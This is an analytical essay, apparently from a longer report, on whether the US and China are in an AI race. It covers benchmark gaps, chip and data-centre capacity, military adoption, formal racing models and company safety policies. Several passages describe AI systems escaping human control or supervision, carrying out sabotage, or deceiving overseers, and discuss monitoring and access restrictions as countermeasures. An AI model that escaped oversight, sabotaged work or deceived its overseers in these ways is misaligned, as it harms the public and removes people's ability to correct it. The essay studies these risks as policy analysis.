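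CAISI found a much larger gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It judged the model, the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated, to be about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability *p* that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

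*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

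Many tests have become so easy that models of different ability can score within a few percentage points of each other. On one set of competition maths problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI belongs to a government that wants America to lead, but it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also found that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

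The research group Epoch AI reaches a similar result with its own index. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

By late 2026 the gap was smaller on at least one measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best model anyone could download on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American model in this category, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

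Raschka compares only models that the public can use, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Overall scores can also hide weaknesses in areas that matter to governments. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an earlier Moonshot model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest leading models. That earlier model had ranked third in the world for general intelligence that month, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The same article quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who calls the American lead "narrow and fragile". A lead of three to eight months fits that description, unless the leader can use those months to do something the other side cannot undo.

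### Chips and data centres

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

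Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, had no access to the Chinese site, so they bought satellite images and counted the cooling units. Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers inside can draw. They estimated 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which seemed to be running. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably in the racks. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would be about 12 percent of Colossus 2.

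Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, far fewer than Colossus 2 has today, at a total cost of $13.3 billion. Two other Chinese sites might match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

Comparing single sites understates the computing power available to Chinese companies, because they also rent it abroad. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that foreign cloud services will give China the equivalent of a million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. A company can train a commercial model on rented machines, but a government preparing for a confrontation with the United States could not count on keeping access to them.

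China also makes far fewer chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's roughly 6 million, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying these two ratios gives Nvidia about 25 times as much new computing power as Huawei. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. The size of the gap also depends on what the US government allows Nvidia to sell to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

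Beijing's effort to close this gap is the best evidence that it is racing. The third round of its national chip fund, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in capital. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, to mobilise the "whole nation" to master advanced chips and basic software. The new five-year plan also calls for high-performance AI chips and supporting software, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment* (2026). In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, which American-led restrictions keep out of China. People who knew about the project called it China's Manhattan Project. They thought 2030 was a more realistic date for working chips than the government's target of 2028.

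This is a state-directed attempt to catch up with a rival, but its goal need not be AGI. Advanced chips also go into phones, cars and missiles, and any large country under an embargo would try to make its own. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. If they thought the race would end in two years, they would have wanted every chip they could get. Their decision makes more sense if Beijing expects a long contest in which depending on America is the greater danger.

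### Military AI

Chinese strategists divide the modernisation of war into three stages: mechanised (engines and armour), "informatised" (sensors and networks) and "intelligentised" (AI in weapons and command). The defence publisher Janes reports that China's new Five-Year Plan prioritises the third stage and emphasises AI and autonomous systems. Both the Chinese and American governments are clearly pursuing AI for military advantage.

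Scharre calls this an "adoption competition". In the interview with Rodriguez, he argued that the two militaries have access to roughly the same technology. The leading American companies might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, but the US military is at least five years behind the American companies in using AI, and perhaps ten. A one-year lead therefore makes no difference, and the advantage goes to whichever military works out how to use AI well. Tanks are an earlier example. In 1940 the French army had about as many as the Germans, some of them better, but the Germans concentrated theirs and equipped them with radios.

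Scharre's other argument is that American defence leaders call AI their top priority, but their budget suggests the top priority is the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft. He puts AI at about 1 percent of the budget, based on a Bloomberg count from a couple of years before his October 2025 interview. Nobody, including the Pentagon, has an exact figure.

The share depends on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's $1.8 billion request for AI in fiscal 2024 was about 0.2 percent of its total request. For fiscal 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or roughly 1.4 percent, though that category includes drones with little AI in them. For 2027 it asked for more than $50 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or between 3 and 4 percent of a $1.5 trillion defence request. Congress decides how much of that the Pentagon gets, but the requested share is clearly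 rising, and Scharre's figure is becoming out of date.

The only estimate of China's military spending on AI dates from 2021. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University studied Chinese military purchases and concluded that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That was less than 1 percent of the official defence budget and similar to what the Pentagon was spending.

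Wallace's test for an arms race, which Scharre applied in 2021, measures growth in total military spending in both countries. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7 percent a year, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold of 10 percent. The American request for 2027 was more than 40 percent higher than the year before. If Congress approved it, only the United States would pass the threshold, and most of the increase would pay for things other than AI. By this standard there is still no AI arms race.

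But the test suits battleships better than software, because a government pays for the whole development of a warship, while private companies have already paid to develop most of the AI that armies buy. A small budget can therefore buy a large change in military power.

The delay of five to ten years also looks too long for some uses. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to give its staff access to the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. The reported use of AI against Venezuela and Iran points to a shorter delay too. Analysing intelligence with a new model is easier than reorganising an army around it, so Scharre may still be right about how long reorganisation takes. He also expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where an attacker needs no new vehicles or factories. A lead of a few months could matter there.

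Neither military has an obvious advantage in adopting AI. Scharre observes that armed forces rarely know what works until they fight, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. The United States has much more combat experience, but it also has more old equipment and established practices to protect.

### Adoption in the economy

Beijing's most specific goals concern the use of AI in ordinary life. Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that the AI+ targets are more than 70 percent adoption of "intelligent terminals" and AI agents in key sectors by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is meant to have an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The targets are vague enough that a phone with a built-in assistant might count towards them.

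China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that the Five-Year Plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology and puts wide use ahead of an exclusive focus on the frontier. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress". Transformer lists these axes as efficiency, adoption and physical machines. This approach suits the developers because they are short of chips and capital but have plenty of factories and industrial data.

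China does lead in some areas, such as industrial robots. Its factories installed about 295,000 of them in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined and over eight times as many as American factories did, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figure is better evidence of China's ability to automate than of its AI. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, warns that the plan contains "a lot of hype" and that Beijing's enthusiasm does not guarantee success.

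Economic adoption of AI is also the contest that least resembles a race. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients faster takes nothing from an American one. The two countries are still rivals when they compete to supply the rest of the world, or when one uses a stronger economy to pay for a stronger military.

### Who directs the effort?

Private money pays for most American AI. Caixin Global, summarising the Stanford report, puts private investment in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Stanford's figure for China was about $12 billion, though it leaves out much of the money that Chinese governments invest. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together these were worth at most $800 million, less than 0.3 percent of that year's private investment in the United States.

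The US government is nevertheless becoming more involved. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. That November Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data on one platform and train AI for research. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organisations, including the largest AI developers. The mission gives the government a part in AI research, but the companies still decide which general models to build.

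In October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the *Washington Examiner* reported. Reuters reported in December that the task force's first deadlines concern safety teams and outside auditors at AI companies, though its name suggests a crash programme to build superintelligence.

The government can also pressure companies that resist it. During a dispute over military uses of AI, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A Chinese company would find it much harder to sue its defence ministry.

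The Chinese state has more ways to steer its companies than the US government does, including investment funds, licences and planning targets that can affect officials' promotions, but it has not always pushed for speed. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe how policy has cycled between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw China's technology and economy at the time.

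DeepSeek also shows the limits of state planning. Liang funded it with money from his hedge fund, and China's leaders embraced it only once it was succeeding. Liang met Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out and attended a meeting with Xi four weeks later.

### One model, four readings

American and Chinese officials drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's success. In *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) examine what the US government, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and users of Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote about DeepSeek's R1 model in the months after its release. They pay particular attention to the chip DeepSeek used, the H800, another that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the export controls.

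American officials took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls were being evaded. A committee of the House of Representatives accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around them and asked whether other restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Senator Chuck Schumer repeated the description of R1 as AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America in 1957. Xinhua concluded that the controls had failed. It celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere", said that DeepSeek had shattered an "illusion" about holding China back, and argued that sanctions only made Chinese companies innovate for themselves.

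Each government could therefore treat DeepSeek's model as support for what it was already doing. If DeepSeek had struggled, American officials could have said that the controls were working, and Chinese officials could have said that China needed its own chips even more urgently.

The online discussions were less patriotic. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Reddit users were most interested in Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. Investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Neither government drew that conclusion, and American officials used DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for building data centres and power plants faster.

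Liu and Widder conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question and that commentary on the race does not simply describe an existing fact. The second claim goes beyond their evidence. A study of what people write on Reddit and Zhihu can show that they disagree about what a chip means, but it cannot show whether companies and ministries are trying to outdo each other. Users of these sites are also more interested in technology than most people, and many Reddit users are not American. The study is more convincing as evidence that people can be enthusiastic about AI without being enthusiastic about a national race.

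### The race among American companies

Since August 2024 the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year. The record-holding sites listed by Epoch AI are all American and include ones belonging to Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The companies overtake one another so often that a site built to be the world's largest may hold the record for only a few months.

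American companies are also spending far more than any Chinese company. In early 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, had promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years.

The companies often act in response to American rivals. In December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and delayed other projects to focus on improving ChatGPT, because Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken it on several tests. Earlier that year Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. The rivals also do business with each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of SpaceX's Colossus 1, so Anthropic pays a competitor for computing power.

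Chinese companies can affect this race too. A week after R1 came out, Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Many Chinese developers also compete with one another. Moonshot has overtaken DeepSeek, and developers have repeatedly cut prices to win customers from their rivals.

The evidence on money, staff and the timing of releases supports the view that the fiercest race is among American companies. If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still have to worry about Google and Anthropic. China matters more when the US government considers slowing all the American companies down, because a rule that binds them equally removes their fear of falling behind one another but leaves them worried about China.

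## How could a race make loss of control more likely?

Safety work takes time and computing power that a developer could spend on a more capable model. A company with no rivals loses little by testing a new model for another three months, but one with a rival close behind might lose its lead. That gives both competitors a reason to stop testing earlier and accept a higher chance that something goes wrong. If the AI then escapes human control, everyone bears the harm, including developers who were careful and countries that had no part in the race.

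*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a race would also leave researchers less time to study models at each level of capability. If developers reach the next level in six months instead of two years, researchers have a quarter of the time to study models at the present one, and they will probably know less when each new level arrives. This becomes dangerous once models are more capable than anyone knows how to handle safely.

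### The racing model

The best-known formal version of the argument is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

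A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view of someone who expects Chinese AI to enslave Americans.

The number μ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution gains one point, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 (μ = 1) and little if they range from 0 to 10 (μ = 10). A team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

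Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. That equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

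*s* = μ/(*ne*)

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Stronger teams can afford more caution, so try the rule *s* = *kx*, which makes each team's score (1 − *k*)*x*. A team that lowers its safety by ε overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by less than ε/(1 − *k*). Its chance of winning was (*x*/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the probability that all its rivals are weaker. Setting the gain from overtaking against the extra risk, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves (*n* − 1)*ek*/(1 − *k*) = 1. Solving for *k* gives

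*s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

If everyone's capability is public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's, and that would also be its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up is indifferent when *es* = Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford is

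*s* = Δ/*e*

Above that level the runner-up would undercut it. In all three cases *s* cannot exceed 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the average risk of disaster is:

| What the teams know | Enmity *e* = 1 | Enmity *e* = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

The first column is easy to check. With no information, each team chooses a safety of ½. When teams know only their own capability, each sets its safety *s* to half its capability *x*. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages ⅔, so the winner's safety averages ⅓. When everything is public, safety equals the gap between the teams' capabilities, which averages ⅓ for two such numbers.

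Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and halving enmity eliminates the risk when teams have no information. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams and full enmity, the three risks rise to 80, 83 and 83 percent. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = ½, the risk is 3 percent for two teams but 1.3 percent for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

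The paper's formulas only partly support the claim it is often remembered for, that information is dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues write in the abstract that the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but at *e* = ½ in the table, teams that know everyone's capabilities are safer than teams that know only their own, as the body of the paper acknowledges.

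In this model, a narrow lead is the most dangerous position when capabilities are public. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. A large lead leaves room for more safety, and the model assumes the leader always uses it that way. A real government or company might use it for something else.

### What the model leaves out

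These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for the United States and China, and the results are sensitive to both. For example, with μ = 2 instead of 1, two bitter enemies who know nothing about either side's capability would take every precaution.

In the model, any team can be completely safe if it accepts the delay. In reality, no one yet knows how to guarantee that a superintelligence would be safe, so even a single developer with unlimited time would run some risk. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their choices are. Real decision-makers disagree about that, and one who regards loss of control as a hoax might skip precautions even without a rival. The race does not cause that part of the danger. But the model does show that people who understand the risk perfectly might still take it.

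Two other assumptions make the race look more final than it may be. The first is that the team with the highest score always wins, with no luck involved, and the race then ends, so a second team's AI can do no harm. The second is that the teams choose once and cannot watch one another, respond or make a deal. Later models change these assumptions, which changes some of the conclusions.

### Luck, laggards and secrets

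Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, again capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, and as *m* grows the model approaches the original one. At *m* = 6, a state ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

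More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. States that learn about each other may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut their precautions sharply if they find they are nearly level. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

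They also broaden the idea of enmity, which can be high either because two states hate each other or because losing would be very harmful whoever won. Even bitter rivals would not take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet. If Arbel and Tokson are right that no country can turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, enmity in this sense should be fairly low even between Washington and Beijing. People who tell both governments that the winner will rule the world are increasing that enmity.

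In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. That fits loss of control poorly, since the loser's AI could also escape. Emery-Xu and colleagues change the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk. Both sides then become less careful, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. If both sides' precautions matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, the level of safety they choose falls by up to 45 percent.

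Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and urged the government to wait for more calculations. The team showed that this was improbable, but Teller and others still worried until after the first test, in July 1945. The example fits the theory, although the scientists did do the calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical cases to show how the model works, so the cases cannot also be used to test it.

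The models differ on how a wide lead affects risk. In the original one, a wider gap between teams that know each other's capabilities always makes the leader more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford and others, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter enemy that has fallen far behind may have little to lose by taking risks. This matters for export controls, which are meant to widen the gap.

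People seem to behave somewhat like that laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe option. A laboratory game cannot reproduce the pressures on a president or chief executive, who has advisers and much more at stake, but the result suggests that the models are right about the direction of the effect.

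### Would a bigger danger stop the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would race however large the potential catastrophe, because it would hurt each of them equally whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when a developer compares moving first with letting a rival move first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk until the more capable firm goes beyond what that knowledge covers. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader waits for safety research to catch up.

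The point at which both would do better to slow down together has a simple formula. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing pays both firms more than racing when the risk of disaster per year exceeds

(1 − *g*)(α − β)

If racing would make both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, slowing to that pace would halve their profit growth. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it removes more than a 5 percent annual chance of losing everything. In a middle range of risk, though, racing and pacing are both stable, so two firms that would prefer to go slowly could still be stuck in a race.

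The two papers differ over what happens when one side stops. If the rival will carry on and cause a catastrophe anyway, the danger gives the other side no reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival is afraid too, so it catches up and then also waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on the rival believing in the danger. An American company considering stopping has to judge whether its competitors and the Chinese government are frightened enough to stop as well.

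Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the original advice about secrecy. In a race that happens once, learning that a rival is close gives a firm a reason to cut corners, but in a race that continues for years, the same knowledge lets each side check that the other is keeping to its pace. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more rewarding and restraint harder to maintain. The real race is closer to the continuing one, since companies release new models every few months. The unreleased models at the leading American companies are the kind of secret that makes pacing harder.

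### American rivals and Chinese ones

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the two sources of pressure separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model includes three American companies and no Chinese ones, and each company decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to when AI surpasses the best human experts in every field.

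In Gan's main scenario, the three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that limited all three equally, set to maximise their combined payoff without counting harm to anyone else, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. The companies would therefore be better off under the rule even if they cared only about themselves.

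The 75 percent is an input, taken from a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. What the model adds is an account of why the companies go faster than suits them. A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the accumulated danger by more than a certain hurdle:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize, and κ is how much arriving early improves the odds of winning it. With three companies, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a rule that applied to all three companies, it would be 0.25 percent, because delaying everyone equally doesn't change who wins, and because the industry as a whole counts all of the danger, while each company alone counts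 only a third of it.

Nearly all of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. But Gan chose κ so that the companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes a strong contest and cannot be used as evidence for one. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts on average for less than half of the gap in risk between racing and following a common rule. The rest arises because each company considers only its own share of the danger.

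In the model, one company's restraint has a limited effect. If it almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. More safety research also helps less than one might expect. When all three companies raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the risk falls only to 54 percent, because they respond to the safer technology by racing faster. The voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump in September require audits but do not limit speed, so they do not slow the race in the model.

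A slower race is not always safer. Gan's companies face some danger every month they run a powerful model, even if they are not training a better one. If they learned nothing from safety research, a slower race would only prolong their exposure to that danger.

A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), addresses China through a scenario in which a follower country is six months behind the leader. The follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes twelve months instead of six. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely. The 81 percent figure is derived from the scenario's assumptions about the size of the lead and the time needed to close it, not measured.

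Safety rules in one country can increase the danger to the world. Some of the rules Gan tests make the leader's own companies safer but slow them down mostly near the end, when the models are most capable. That gives a follower that is still racing time to catch up with very dangerous systems of its own. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid much of this problem. The finding supports the view that America cannot regulate without accounting for China, but not the view that it should have no rules.

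On this account, rivalry among American companies is enough to explain why none of them slows down alone, and competition with China limits how long Washington could slow them all down. The timing of some events fits this explanation. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading AI companies, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recounts that they were concerned release dates were coming before safety. DeepSeek did not release R1 until the following January, so alarm about that model cannot have caused the problem they described.

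### What companies have put in writing

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, in April 2025. It added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision, which Fortune (2025) reported had drawn criticism, follows the same logic as the racing model.

The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed and the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Those are serious limits, although OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. The clause shows that OpenAI wants the option of weaker safeguards, but it does not show that OpenAI has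 used that option.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its safety policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The earlier policy had committed the company to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments.

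Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the company's explanation that it faces a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened, and that it dropped the promise in anticipation of a race to the bottom.

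The change directly affects loss of control. Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage will not make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic itself promises to publish reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for all leading developers, but does not guarantee it.

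Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic says it will at least maintain its current protections against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It has also added requirements for regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of them. And it has promised to follow the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

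OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, while Anthropic will tighten its own if its rivals' are strong enough. Conditional promises like Anthropic's sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but they work only if companies can check on one another. Without a reliable way to do that, Anthropic's condition may never be met.

Statements by company leaders also suggest a collective action problem, in which a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. Fudenberg and Koh note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics suspect a different motive, since government limits on AI could also protect the leading firms from new competitors.

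Laws can change a company's incentives because they bind its competitors too. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade and manipulate people on a large scale. It later published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers harmful manipulation, along with hacking, weapons and loss of control.

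### Why the models are considered safe

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI that automates research (METR, 2026). It then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, so outside scrutiny seems to have had some effect.

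In its policy, Anthropic also expects that a developer's argument about sabotage by its own models may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", meaning that the models are not yet able to do such harm. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also have to restrict what its models can access, monitor them, and produce evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

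OpenAI had reasoned similarly in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that the models were safe to release. A race removes such limitations. If safety depends on models being too weak to do great harm, each improvement reduces the margin of safety, and better safeguards have to arrive in time to make up for it.

Weak safeguards alone would not show that competition caused them. A company with no rivals might have the same gaps, because nobody has a reliable way to detect misalignment. Similarly, OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July, one of the events behind "Skynet Day", could equally have resulted from haste or an ordinary mistake. There is good evidence that companies expect competition to affect their safeguards, but much less evidence that competition has already made a particular model more dangerous.

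### When safety sells

Some precautions make a better product, although the racing model treats every precaution as a delay. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had trained a model to follow instructions, and that people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that lacked this training. The method came from alignment research and helped make ChatGPT possible. Businesses do not want an AI agent that deletes their files, and an army gains nothing from a weapon that might attack its own soldiers. In the model's terms, precautions like these raise a team's score.

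This is a good reason to doubt that competition will make companies abandon safety entirely, and it applies in both countries, since Chinese companies have customers too. But buyers mostly reward the safety they can observe, such as a chatbot that doesn't make things up or an agent that follows instructions. They cannot easily tell whether a model that behaves well in daily use would still do so if it had the chance to escape supervision. If it did escape, most of the harm would fall on people who never bought it.

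Reputation can also give companies a reason to move fast. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) lists it among the advantages a company gains by being first, along with data, talented staff and customers who find it inconvenient to switch. The paper warns that companies could cut their spending on responsible development until even the winner barely benefits.

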